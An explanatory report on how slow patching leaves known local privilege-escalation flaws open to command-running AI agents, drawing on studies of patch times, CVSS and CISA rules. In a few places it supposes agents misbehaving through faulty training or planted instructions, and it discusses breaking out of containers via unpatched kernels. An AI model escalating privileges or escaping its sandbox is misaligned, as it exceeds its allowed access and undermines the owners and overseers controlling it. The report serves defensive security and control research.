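# How slow patching affects the privilege escalation open to deployed AI agents

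## How fixes reach machines, and what an AI agent starts with

Patch lag is the time between the release of a fix for a software vulnerability and when the fix is active on a given machine. It often lasts weeks or months, during which the flaw is publicly known and the machine is still vulnerable. AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands, now work on many of these machines, including developers' laptops, servers that build and test software, and rented cloud computers. An agent that can run commands already has the access needed to exploit a large class of flaws. The question is how many ways ordinary patch lag gives such an agent to gain higher privileges without discovering any new flaws.

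Patching matters for safety testing as well as for ordinary security. In a control evaluation, researchers test whether the safeguards around a model would hold if the model worked against them, and the result depends partly on whether the machine the agent runs on is up to date.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things on a computer that its owner has not allowed. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. Once a vulnerability is public, it normally has a CVE number, such as CVE-2022-0995, so that vendors, administrators and researchers can identify the same flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, or one that attackers use before any fix exists. A known vulnerability, or n-day, is public and usually has a fix; the n stands for the number of days since the flaw became public.

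Local privilege escalation means gaining higher rights, such as those of an administrator ("root" on Linux), on a machine where one can already run programs. A human intruder usually attempts it after breaking in. Many agents work inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate a program from its host (the machine on which the agent or the sandbox runs). The common kinds of sandbox are virtual machines and containers. A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and permissions. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so a program inside one may be able to reach an unpatched flaw in that kernel.

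### From private report to restart

A fix usually begins when a researcher privately reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, who confirm it and write a correction. This can take days or many months, but it doesn't count as patch lag because there is nothing to install yet. The flaw may already have a CVE number at this stage, since the bodies that assign these numbers can reserve one before they publish any details, according to *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

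The correction then goes into the original project. For open-source software, this can reveal the flaw before the announcement, because anyone can read the changed code and a careful reader may work out what was wrong. The announcement itself can omit the effect that makes the fix urgent. Citrix released a fix for a flaw in its NetScaler network appliances on 30 June 2026 and described the effect as instability. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a site on security compliance, reports that the research firm watchTowr Labs showed on 14 August that the flaw let outsiders run their own code, that attacks began soon afterwards, and that CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 August. Given what Citrix told customers in June, an administrator could reasonably have left the update for the next quarterly maintenance window.

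Linux users mostly get their software from a distributor such as Debian, Red Hat or Ubuntu rather than straight from the original project. When the project fixes a flaw, the distributor's staff adapt the fix to each older version they still support, test it and publish it. Until the fix is published, a machine's owner can do little except apply a temporary workaround. Akamai, a company that rents out cloud servers, suggested one to customers whose distributor had not yet fixed a Linux privilege escalation flaw disclosed on 29 April 2026. The distributor's delay also makes patch lag figures hard to compare, because the same machines can have a longer lag in a study that counts from the project's own fix than in one that counts from the distributor's release.

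Most people who complain about slow patching mean slow installation. A laptop may update itself overnight, but a server more often waits for someone to test the update and agree on a time to install it. A machine missing from the organisation's inventory can wait for years because nobody has scheduled its update.

Even after a fix is installed, it may not be active, because the computer can keep running the old copy it has already loaded. An application picks up its new version when it restarts. For a shared library, which is code that many programs load, every program using the old version has to restart. The kernel stays in memory until the whole machine restarts, so an installed kernel update has no effect before then unless the administrator uses live patching, which changes parts of the running kernel. Tiger Computing, a Linux support company, notes that live patching costs money, needs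 its own management and handles only some kinds of fix. It says that after the April flaw, teams installed the update and closed their tickets while many machines kept running the vulnerable kernel for hours or days.

Tiger Computing sells help with this problem and gives no counts, so its account doesn't show how common the gap is. The mechanism alone is reason to distrust any record that treats "installed" as "fixed". The gap is serious for privilege escalation because the kernel keeps ordinary accounts separate from root, and containers separate from their host.

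### Survival curves and patch times

Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops, all vulnerable on the day a fix comes out. The figures here are invented.

| Days since the fix | Laptops still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 7 | 700 |
| 20 | 500 |
| 60 | 250 |
| 150 | 100 |
| 365 | 40 |

These numbers can be plotted as a survival curve, which shows the share of vulnerable machines still unpatched at each point in time. The 50% patch time, when half the laptops have the fix, is 20 days, and the 90% patch time is 150 days. An average would be a poor substitute because 40 laptops are still unpatched after a year, and averaging only the others would leave out the worst cases.

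An agent that starts work on a randomly chosen laptop on day 60 has a one in four chance of finding the flaw unpatched. If agents start on ten randomly chosen laptops that day, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A fleet can therefore remain quite exposed even when most of its laptops are patched. New flaws also appear before old ones are patched, so the number open on one machine at any moment depends on how often flaws appear as well as how quickly they are patched.

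Remediation records generally count vulnerability instances, each being one vulnerability on one machine. Five flaws on the 1,000 laptops make 5,000 instances, and a few neglected machines can account for most of the instances still open. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, which summarises several years of research on such records, found that organisations closed half of vulnerabilities within about a month and left 16% open for more than a year. Closing half took 36 days for Microsoft systems and 369 days for network appliances. The data are some years old, so the long tail matters more here than the exact figures.

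### Priorities built around outside attackers

No organisation can fix every vulnerability at once, so defenders rank them. They do this with an outside attacker in mind, someone who must first get in over a network, so flaws that need a local account tend to rank below flaws that need none. An agent with a command line has a local account by design. If lower-ranked flaws wait longer for a fix, the ones that stay open longest include many that an agent is well placed to use.

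The premise about ranking holds up well for severity scores. The usual one is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and is owned by the non-profit FIRST. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) rates severity higher the more remote an attacker can be, on the assumption that more people could attack across a network than could get physical access to the device. It also rates severity highest when the attacker doesn't need to already have any privileges.

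The size of the penalty can be calculated from the equations in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, the older version behind many published scores. A flaw that gives complete control of a machine, with no special difficulty and no help from a user, scores 9.8 if an attacker can use it over the network without an account. A flaw that does the same damage but needs local access and an ordinary account scores 7.8, which lowers its rating from Critical, which begins at 9.0, to High. If the second flaw also crosses a sandbox boundary, its score rises to 8.8, which is still below Critical.

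The label affects how soon a flaw is patched. Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* puts a standard local privilege escalation at 8.4 (the score if the flaw needs no privileges) and notes that many organisations patch outside their normal schedule only for Critical flaws. In those organisations, a local flaw waits for the next scheduled round of patching.

CVSS was never meant to be the only basis for setting patching priorities. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page explaining the scores in the US vulnerability database, warns that the score does not measure risk. Organisations can adjust the score to their own environment, and one that runs agents could raise the scores of local flaws. But FIRST acknowledges that public databases typically supply only the base score and leave the adjustment to the user.

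The other common guide is CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, though the premise fits it less well. CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, a clear remedy and reliable evidence of real attacks. Ease of exploitation is not a criterion, so local flaws qualify like any others. On 26 August 2026, CISA added three old Linux privilege escalation flaws, two of them from 2015. An agent could also use flaws that have published demonstration code but no recorded attacks, which the catalogue omits because CISA does not count research or demonstrations as exploitation.

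Local flaws fall further behind when it comes to deadlines. In June 2026 CISA replaced its patching rules for federal agencies with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, under which, as Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reported, agencies no longer have to prioritise by CVSS. Four facts now set the deadline: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploitation, and whether success gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations. These are the eight for flaws that give total control:

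| Flaw giving total control | Machine not publicly exposed | Machine publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not automatable | Next scheduled upgrade | 14 days |
| In KEV, not automatable | 14 days | 3 days, with a check for intrusion |
| Not in KEV, automatable | 60 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, automatable | 3 days, with a check for intrusion | 3 days, with a check for intrusion |

The table has no category for local flaws. A flaw counts as automatable only if an attacker can reliably automate every step from reconnaissance through delivery to exploitation. Most local flaws probably don't qualify, because an attacker needs a foothold on the machine before delivering the exploit. If so, a local flaw that gives total control of an internal machine but is not in the KEV catalogue can wait until the next scheduled upgrade or rebuild, which may be a long time. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026)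 reports CISA's analysis of one large agency, where over 60% of vulnerability instances qualified for this deferral and 1% fell into the three-day category.

This does not relax the earlier directives, which covered internet-accessible systems and KEV entries and so also set no deadline for an unlisted flaw on an internal machine. The new directive binds only federal agencies, and its full timelines apply from about 7 December 2026. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that contractors and cloud providers may still find its terms in their contracts. Among the August additions, the three Linux flaws got two weeks, while flaws in NetScaler and Microsoft SQL Server got three days. A flaw in a .NET library also got two weeks, so the deadlines do not strictly follow whether a flaw is local or remote.

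CISA (2026) justified the directive partly by the prospect that AI will shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes. That concern is about outside attackers who use AI. None of the four facts concerns whether a machine runs code that its owner does not fully trust. Akamai applied that test to the April flaw, calling the fix most urgent where customers let external code run under an ordinary account, including in containers.

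The weakest step in the argument is the inference that local flaws are patched later because they are ranked lower. Cyentia found that organisations closed vulnerabilities with the lowest CVSS scores fastest and those scoring 10 among the slowest. If a high score does so little to speed up patching, local flaws may wait no longer than remote ones. Evidence of a working exploit seemed to matter more, especially in large organisations, which put off fixing flaws without known exploits for hundreds of days. The concern about agents holds even if local flaws are patched as quickly as others, because they still stay open for weeks on machines where agents work.

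### Laptop, build server, disposable sandbox

FIRST's definition of a local attack includes one made through a terminal session, for example over SSH, a standard way of logging in to a remote machine. An agent's command line fits that definition. CVSS treats the need for ordinary privileges as an obstacle to an attacker, but the agent's account usually has them already. An agent might attempt such an attack because its training went wrong, or because someone planted instructions in material that it reads. What it would gain depends on where it runs.

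On a developer's laptop, the agent typically runs under the developer's own account. It can already read the source code and often the access keys, so it could do a good deal of harm without privilege escalation. Administrator rights would also let it control security software, logs and other people's accounts. How quickly the laptop gets patched depends heavily on the developer's willingness to restart it.

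A build server automatically compiles and tests code for a whole team. It may run many people's jobs side by side and hold the credentials for releasing software, so escalation gains more here and can turn access to one job into access to everyone's. ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that such developer infrastructure is often left out of inventories and patch schedules because a team sets it up for convenience and nobody takes charge of it afterwards. Its evidence comes from a single product, the code-hosting service Gitea, but the pattern is plausible.

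A disposable cloud sandbox exists for a single task. Restarting is not an obstacle because each task gets a new sandbox, but the sandbox starts from a stored image, and an old image contains old flaws. Akamai kept its older Linux images available after the April flaw, partly to avoid breaking customers' automated deployments. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, root gives the agent control of that temporary machine, and the agent would need another flaw to reach the host. If the sandbox is a container, it uses the host's kernel. The host may have been running since long before the task began, so even a new container's kernel can be months out of date. Akamai had updated the images for its managed container service, but customers with existing deployments still had to replace or patch the machines already in use.

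## Measurements on personal, office and developer machines

Most programs on a laptop never accept network connections, so a network scan reveals little about how well patched the laptop is. Researchers instead use records from security or update software on the machine itself. These records can cover millions of machines, but the large collections come from Windows machines, and the academic studies follow applications such as browsers and document readers, not the operating system.

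The focus on applications is a limitation when the machine's user is an agent. A flaw in a document reader typically lets an outsider run code with the user's rights, which an agent working under the user's account already has. The flaws that would raise an agent's privileges are mostly in the operating system and in programs that run with administrator rights. Application records are still good evidence of how long a fix takes to spread across machines that people switch off, neglect and take home.

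### Ten programs on 8.4 million computers

In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Nappa, Johnson and colleagues traced 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows programs, including Chrome, Firefox, Adobe Reader and Word, on 8.4 million computers. The vulnerabilities became public between 2008 and 2012. The data came from users of Symantec's security products who had agreed to share records of the program files they downloaded. Each version of a program has its own recognisable file, so the researchers could see when a vulnerable version arrived on a computer and when a patched one followed. They sorted the vulnerabilities into 408 groups, each affecting exactly the same versions, and estimated a survival curve for each group.

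Some computers drop out of such data before they patch, for instance when the owner removes the Symantec software. Counting them as patched would make the curve fall too quickly, and counting them as permanently unpatched would make it fall too slowly. The researchers used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics, which counts each of these computers as vulnerable until the day it disappears and excludes it afterwards.

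The median time for a fix to reach half of the vulnerable computers was 45 days. This slightly understates the delay, because the median leaves out the 22% of groups in which fewer than half of the computers had the fix when observation ended. Fixes reached 90% of the computers in only 37% of the groups. Fixes for Chrome, which updated itself automatically from its first version, reached half of the vulnerable computers in 15 days, compared with 79 days for Word and 247 for Flash Player. Fixes for Wireshark, a network analysis tool that users had to update by hand, did not reach half of the computers in any group.

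Nappa and colleagues measured a 90% patch time of 246 days for Chrome, whereas Dübendorfer and colleagues had earlier found 97% of active Chrome copies on the new version within 21 days. The earlier study counted the version numbers that browsers send to Google's servers, so it missed copies that nobody opened. Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed and forgotten. An agent can start a forgotten program as easily as one in daily use, so the 246-day figure is the better guide to what it would find.

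The study could not detect when someone uninstalled a program, which makes patching look slower than it was. It recorded when an update was installed but not the restart that makes it active, which makes patching look faster. Over half of the computers were in the United States, and all had security software, so their owners may have been more careful than most.

### How much faster developers patched

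The same records give a separate figure for software developers. The records contained no job titles, so the researchers inferred each user's work from the software installed. A computer counted as a developer's if it had programming software such as Visual Studio, Eclipse or Python, or a version control system such as Git. Reverse engineering, network analysis or forensics tools marked a security analyst, and business software from companies such as SAP or Citrix marked a "professional". A computer could belong to more than one group. The table gives the median number of days until half of the vulnerable computers had a fix.

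| Group | Computers | All ten programs | Firefox | Adobe Reader | Flash Player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security analysts | 369 | 18 | 13 | 27 | 51 |
| Software developers | 32,978 | 24 | 23 | 68 | 114 |
| Professionals | 112,641 | 30 | 25 | 103 | 201 |
| All users | 8.4 million | 45 | 36 | 188 | 247 |

Developers patched almost twice as fast as users in general, but a typical fix still took more than three weeks to reach half of their computers, and a Flash fix took nearly four months. Their lead was smallest for Firefox and largest for Adobe Reader, which users in general patched very slowly. This may be because developers were mainly better at updates that needed some effort, in which case automatic updating has probably narrowed the gap since.

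The developer label is imprecise. Many people have Python installed only because another program needed it, and the researchers call their own rules simple heuristics. The order of the groups is believable, but the exact gap between 24 and 45 days deserves little weight.

### When the exploit arrives

Nappa and colleagues also measured how many computers had the fix by the time an exploit was available. For 54 of the vulnerabilities, they found the date of the first recorded exploit in either Symantec's antivirus detections or a public database of exploit code. For the median vulnerability, 86% of the vulnerable computers were still unpatched on that date. So at most 14% had the fix when an exploit first became available, and probably fewer, because an exploit usually exists for some time before anyone records it.

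The share of computers still vulnerable when exploit code appeared varied widely around that median, from 11% to 100%. The 54 vulnerabilities are also a selected group, since somebody thought each of them worth writing an exploit for. They are still relevant because an agent that relies on published exploit code can only use flaws of this kind. In these data, the code typically appeared while about six in seven machines were still vulnerable.

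Most of the delay came after a fix existed, so the software makers were not its main cause. Patching began within a week before or after the public announcement for 77% of the vulnerabilities, and within a month for 92%.

### A second copy of the same flaw

A survival curve treats patching as a single event, but one computer can contain several copies of the same flawed code. Dumitraș (2015), a co-author of the study, gives the example of CVE-2011-0611, which affected both Adobe Flash Player and Adobe Reader. Reader had its own library for playing Flash content in PDF documents, and the two products were updated through different channels. Someone who updated Flash Player could reasonably think the flaw was gone while the copy in Reader was still vulnerable.

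People got second copies through ordinary software installs. Printer drivers sometimes installed an old version of Reader so that the customer could open the manual. Each new major version of Reader went into its own folder and left the previous one in place. Half of the computers in the study had Flash both as a browser plugin and as part of Adobe Air, a system for running web applications on the desktop. A fully patched computer could become vulnerable again when its owner installed software that included the old code.

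Eighty of the vulnerabilities were in code that two applications shared. The median gap between the two applications' fixes was 11 days, and the longest was 118. Only seven of the 80 vulnerabilities were fixed in both applications on the same day. Until the second fix came out, attackers could study the first to learn about the flaw in the other application.

Patch times can miss this problem. The study counted a computer as patched once a fixed version first arrived after a vulnerable one, even though a forgotten older copy could still leave the flaw on its disk. Nappa and colleagues recommend that updaters search the disk for every installed version. They also discuss letting the makers of shared libraries deliver security fixes directly, whichever program the library came with. That would remove the wait for each program's own update, but a new library version can break a program that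 hasn't been tested with it.

### Prompt users still had open flaws

In *Patch Me If You Can*, Sarabi, Zhu and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of users from that of software makers. They modelled how promptly users applied updates, using measurements from more than 400,000 Windows machines and four applications. Users who updated promptly had fewer open vulnerabilities, as did users of programs that made updating easy. But it mattered more how often new vulnerabilities became public and how quickly the software maker released patches.

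This fits with the finding that most of the delay on any single flaw came after its fix existed, because Sarabi and colleagues were looking at all the flaws open on a machine at once. Chrome shows how the two measures differ. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) analysed 454 Chrome vulnerabilities from a period of about three years and found that half of the company computers it studied had a typical fix within 18 days. If a user installed every fix exactly 18 days after its release, and every flaw affected the version in use, roughly eight known Chrome flaws would be open on an average day. Halving the delay would still leave about four, so a machine can have several known flaws open even when the median patch time is short.

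### Company computers from 2015 to 2017

Kotzias and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2015 study, again used Symantec data, this time to measure patching in companies. Their analysis of personal computers covered 23 million Windows machines in about 25,000 companies, from April 2015 to December 2017, and nearly 1,900 vulnerabilities in 12 applications. On average, it took 67 days for half of the machines to be patched and 200 days for 90%. Half of these vulnerabilities had CVSS scores of 9 or more, so a Critical rating did not guarantee a quick fix.

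Four applications appear in both studies. The figures are days since patching began.

| Application | 50%, consumers, 2008–2012 | 50%, companies, 2015–2017 | 90%, consumers, 2008–2012 | 90%, companies, 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 18 | 246 | 78 |
| Firefox | 36 | 25 | 179 | 161 |
| Thunderbird | 27 | 23 | 129 | 98 |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 78 | 219 | 234 |

Kotzias and colleagues read this as a sign that companies patch faster than consumers, while noting that the periods differ. The comparison is weaker than that caveat suggests, because they left out machines that never patched a given vulnerability, whereas the earlier study counted such machines as vulnerable for as long as they stayed in its data. At the end of the company study, 6.2 million of the 13.9 million computers with Adobe Reader were unpatched, as were 11 million of the 15.8 million with Internet Explorer.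 Some of these had dropped out of the data, but the real 90% patch time was probably well above 200 days.

In the consumer column, Reader's 219 days comes only from the 13% of its update groups that ever reached 90% patched, so it describes the exceptional cases where patching went well. Neither column reliably shows how long the last tenth of machines takes to patch.

Patching speed varied more between companies than between industries. Among companies with at least 1,000 machines, the ten fastest patched 90% of them in under 10 days, while the ten slowest took 500 days on average. Software companies ranked sixth out of 67 industries, taking 55 days to patch half of their machines and 160 days to patch 90%. These figures cover all staff, including accountants and salespeople, not just developers. Very few companies seemed to have switched off automatic updates, so that probably doesn't explain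 why the slow ones were slow.

The study also found that 466,000 computers in 43% of the companies were still running Windows XP in 2017, though Microsoft had ended support in April 2014. Once support ends, newly found flaws normally stay open until someone replaces the system. Internet-facing servers, which the study measured by scanning, took longer than personal computers to reach 90% patched.

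All three academic studies are now dated. Flash Player and Internet Explorer have been discontinued, and browsers update themselves far more reliably than they did in 2010. The patching curves probably still have the same shape, with the first half of machines patched fairly quickly and the last of them very slowly.

### Windows patches in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures come mostly from companies that sell update or security software. Williams (2026), in *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks*, reports data from Acronis, a backup and security company, on small and midsize businesses in the second half of 2025. The median time to install a Microsoft patch was 7.7 days, and the slowest tenth of installations took 38.6 days or more. Updates for other companies' applications were quicker, with a median of 5.7 days, and the slowest tenth took 24.9 days or more. The median for Microsoft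 patches varied by country, from about four days to nearly 15.

This is much shorter than the 67 days in the earlier company study. Some of the improvement must be real, but the two figures measure different things. Acronis has data on machines whose owners use its software, and a service provider often manages them. Williams also doesn't say whether the count starts when Microsoft releases a patch or when Acronis's software first detects that a machine needs it.

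The median may also cover only completed installations, which would leave out every patch that a machine skipped. A machine that skips a patch stays vulnerable until it installs a later one. In Acronis's snapshot, only 3.6% of Microsoft patches had the status "installed", while 49.6% were new or pending and 44.9% were obsolete, generally because a newer patch had replaced them. Another 1.1% were waiting for a restart, about one for every three recorded as installed. This gives a rough idea of how common the gap between installing and activating a fix is on Windows, but a single snapshot can't show how long the wait lasts.

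Larger organisations seem to patch more slowly. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of a sample of enterprise devices had installed a Windows update two weeks after its release, so the median was over 14 days, about twice Acronis's figure for smaller businesses. Vakulov (2026), in *Mean Time to Breach*, cites a report by the software company Automox in which half of organisations take five days or more to patch. That figure is compatible with either of the others. It appears to come from a survey, in which case it reflects what administrators believe more than what machines have installed.

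Older Microsoft data show how much depends on the way a company manages its updates. BornCity's *Microsoft touts top-notch monthly Windows update efficiency* gives figures from ten million devices between December 2020 and February 2021:

| How the devices got their updates | Up to date after 14 days | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Managed through the cloud, or by a company that had modernised its process | 92.5% | 93.6% |
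| Managed by Microsoft Update | 73.2% | 78.8% |
| Managed by a company with an older process | 55.0% | 80.0% |

Microsoft had an interest in the result, since it was encouraging customers to adopt the methods in the first row. Even with those methods, the share hardly rose between the second week and the fourth, so about one device in 16 was still behind after a month. Microsoft's stated goal for its own devices is to install all new updates, including Visual Studio updates, within 30 days of release. So even a company with strong reasons to patch Windows quickly plans for up to a month.

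These Windows figures bear more directly on privilege escalation than the application studies do. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* counts 1,130 vulnerabilities in that year's monthly Microsoft releases. Of these, 38.3%, or about 36 a month, were elevation of privilege flaws (Microsoft's term for privilege escalation), though no single machine would have all the affected products. The releases come four or five weeks apart, so a machine that always took 38.6 days to install them, the start of Acronis's slowest tenth, would never be fully up to date.

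### Missing figures for Macs, Linux and developers

None of these sources measures Macs or Linux laptops, on which many developers work. Nappa and colleagues argue that their results may carry over to other systems, because popular applications often use the same update mechanism across systems. That is reasonable for Firefox but not for the operating system itself, since Apple and the Linux distributors each deliver fixes and ask for restarts in their own way. Kotzias and colleagues warn that computers running other operating systems may well differ from the Windows machines they studied.

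The 24-day figure from the 2015 study is also the only one of these figures specific to developers. Developers today might patch faster than other users if they know more about updates, or more slowly because they have long-running work open that a restart would interrupt and install a lot of software that no company administrator has chosen.

Acronis's threat report for the second half of 2025, which draws on over a million endpoints, provides limited evidence on that last point (Acronis, 2026). Among the ten products with known vulnerabilities that affected the most clients, four were Microsoft development tools or frameworks or the Java runtime. Visual Studio 2010 affected 21.5% of clients, and .NET 8.0, a framework that many Windows programs need to run, affected 18%. It seems unlikely that a fifth of small businesses still write software with a tool from 2010, so other programs may have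 installed parts of it and left them behind, as printer drivers once did with Adobe Reader. The table counts clients and flaws but doesn't include patch times, so we can't tell from it how long any of this software had been out of date.

### Old browser code inside AI code editors

The problem of the second copy recurs in the tools that developers use to run agents. In October 2025, OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* counted at least 94 published vulnerabilities in the browser component of Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in AI agents. The company estimated that the editors had 1.8 million users between them. Google's Chromium project, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, had already fixed these flaws, but the latest releases of both editors still contained the old code.

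The cause is a chain of four projects. Electron, a framework for building desktop programs with web technology, includes a copy of Chromium, which supplies the browser engine. Microsoft's editor VS Code uses Electron, and Cursor and Windsurf are forks of VS Code, meaning copies that their makers develop separately. A Chromium fix reaches the developer only after each later project has adopted it from the one before.

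The delay arose between VS Code and its two forks. In an earlier analysis, OX Security found that VS Code kept its copy of Chromium up to date, while both forks used a VS Code version four releases old and a Chromium version six major releases old. It counted at least 80 known vulnerabilities in the forks at the time, including four in CISA's KEV catalogue. In the later count, the forks' last Chromium update dated from 21 March 2025, almost seven months before OX contacted their makers. By comparison, the 2015 study found a median gap of 11 days between patches for two programs with shared code.

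A developer who installed every new version of Cursor on the day it came out would still have had the old Chromium, and an inventory comparing the installed version of Cursor with the latest release would have shown no patch lag. The lag appears only when measured from the date of Chromium's own fix.

The figure of 94 is a count of flaws in a component, and OX, which sells security products, did not show that all of them could be exploited in the editors. OX acknowledged in an earlier analysis that a browser vulnerability may not apply directly to a desktop program. Many of the flaws also matter less for the editor's own agent than for outsiders, because the agent usually already has the same rights as the editor. They could matter more where the editor restricts which commands its agent may run, if that restriction does not cover the part with the flaw.

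OX contacted Windsurf and Cursor on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied when OX published its findings. Cursor said the reported issue was out of scope, and OX objected that this ignored the other 93 vulnerabilities.

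## Measurements on servers

Researchers measure patching on servers either by scanning the internet for the software version each server reports or by using the records that security products keep as organisations find and fix vulnerabilities. A scan can cover millions of machines without their owners' cooperation, but it only detects programs that accept network connections. The security products' records also cover operating systems and internal machines, but only in organisations that pay for those products.

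### Scans of 73 million company servers

Many server programs send a short text, called a banner, to any computer that connects. The banner often includes the program's name and version, so a researcher who scans repeatedly can tell when the version changes and look up the old version's known vulnerabilities. Kotzias and colleagues credit Durumeric and colleagues with making such scans practical for the whole internet by finding a way to complete one in under an hour. Durumeric's group then tracked the patching of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL.

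For the server half of their company study, Kotzias and colleagues used the same approach, matching banners from 73 million servers in 28,000 companies against 988 vulnerabilities in 112 programs. The scans ran from October 2015 to November 2017. Nearly 18 million of the servers ran a vulnerable program at some point. The median vulnerable server had five known flaws, and the worst tenth had 15 or more.

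On average across the 112 programs, patching half of the servers took 56 days and patching 90% took 282 days. The same companies took slightly longer to patch half of their personal computers (67 days), but reached 90% almost three months sooner. The researchers suggest that servers lag because their programs lack automatic updates. The table lists some of the most common programs.

| Program | Use | Vulnerable servers | 50% patch time (days) | 90% patch time (days) |
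|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | Remote login | 4.5 million | 22 | 317 |
| Apache HTTP Server | Web | 2.7 million | 24 | 323 |
| Microsoft IIS | Web | 2.7 million | 32 | 552 |
| vsftpd | File transfer | 0.8 million | 7 | 216 |
| Nginx | Web | 0.4 million | 162 | 346 |
| Exim | Email | 0.05 million | 16 | 480 |

Another 1.5 million servers, about 8% of the vulnerable ones, received no upgrade during the study. The patch times exclude these servers, just as the patch times for personal computers exclude machines that were never patched. If they were included, the share patched by day 282 would be closer to 82% than to 90%.

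The 22-day figure for OpenSSH may also understate how long a typical company takes to patch. Only 8% of the companies patched half of their servers within 56 days. Even the ten industries that patched fastest took about 174 days to patch half of their SSH servers. The study doesn't explain why the overall figure is so much lower. A likely reason is that hosting providers own a large share of the servers and patch them quickly, which would lower the pooled figure even if banks and manufacturers patch slowly.

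The study also treated each internet address as one server. Cloud companies reassign addresses, and when a new machine takes over an old one's address, the change of version looks like a patch. The researchers checked every week which company held each address, but that would miss a change of machine within one company. These missed changes make patching look faster than it was, while misinterpreted version numbers in the scans make it look slower.

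### Fixes that leave the version number unchanged

When a Linux distributor backports a fix, adapting it to an older version of a program, the main version number stays the same. A scanner that compares this number with a list of vulnerable versions will count a patched server as vulnerable. Kotzias and colleagues don't describe any correction for backports in their server analysis, so some of the slowest servers in the table may already have had the fix.

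West and Moore, in *Longitudinal Study of Internet-Facing OpenSSH Update Patterns*, showed how much the main version number can exaggerate patching delays. Ubuntu's OpenSSH banner normally includes the distributor's own patch number next to the main version. In one example, the main version dated from October 2017 and the patch from March 2019. In a scan from August 2020, 4.8 million of the 14.7 million OpenSSH servers ran Ubuntu. About 80% of these looked more than three years out of date by main version, but the patch numbers showed that about 80% had the latest patch. Red Hat also backports many fixes but doesn't put the patch number in the banner, so nobody can make the same correction for its servers from outside.

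A single scan can't show how quickly servers were patched, so the second figure doesn't support West and Moore's conclusion that about 80% of these servers apply patches immediately. Ubuntu released its last fix for the flaws they studied in February 2019, so by August 2020 even a slow administrator had had 18 months to install it. Their weekly scans from late 2015 to the end of 2019 are better evidence. For most of that time, between 40% and 80% of the servers were missing at least one OpenSSH security fix that Ubuntu had already published. The share fell to nearly 20% at one point in early 2018, then jumped again when the next fix came out.

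The same scans show how much delay the distributor adds. Ubuntu backported fixes for 20 of the 27 OpenSSH vulnerabilities published in the period, a median of 12 days after official publication. But OpenSSH fixed four of them in December 2016, and Ubuntu did not backport those fixes until January 2018. For one of these four, the number of vulnerable servers kept rising throughout 2017, and then administrators patched more than a million servers soon after the backport appeared. West and Moore repeatedly saw administrators respond to the backport, while the public announcement and OpenSSH's own release had little visible effect.

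An agent on one of those servers would have found the flaw open for 13 months, however careful the administrator was. A study that measured delay from Ubuntu's release of the fix would count none of those months. Ubuntu never backported a fix for the other seven vulnerabilities, one of which was disputed. As a result, almost every server had at least one published OpenSSH flaw for most of the period studied. But 18 of the 27 flaws had severity scores below 7, and many would have been of little use to an attacker.

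### Old flaws, and flaws that scans can't detect

More recent scan data come from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch*, looked at 30 months of Shodan's daily counts of systems with flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue. Shodan could identify only 200 to 250 of the roughly 1,380 flaws then in the catalogue. For most of these, the number of vulnerable systems fell slowly and roughly linearly, then levelled off.

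The count for a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server fell sharply in late April and early May 2023, just after Microsoft ended support for Exchange 2013. Kopriva concludes that organisations were retiring the old servers, not patching faster. Retirements may also explain much of the slow decline in other charts. Kopriva judged the charts by eye and did not calculate patch times. Several of the flaws were already years old when the data began, so the charts mostly show the slow later stage of patching and miss the first weeks, when patching is fastest.

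Scans have a more basic limitation for privilege escalation, because the main sources of such flaws are the kernel and local programs that run with administrator rights. A server's banner describes the program that answers the connection. It normally gives no kernel version and doesn't list those local programs. One of Kopriva's charts is an exception because it covers CVE-2019-0211, a privilege escalation flaw in the Apache web server, whose banner includes its version. Scans also miss servers behind company firewalls, where many build servers are.

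The scan studies are therefore mainly useful as evidence of how administrators behave. Administrators patch many servers within weeks of a fix's release but leave a substantial minority unpatched for most of a year. Remediation records are the better source for internal machines and operating systems.

### Forty-three days or nine

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully remediated 26% of their KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The median organisation had 16 KEV vulnerabilities to patch, up from 11.

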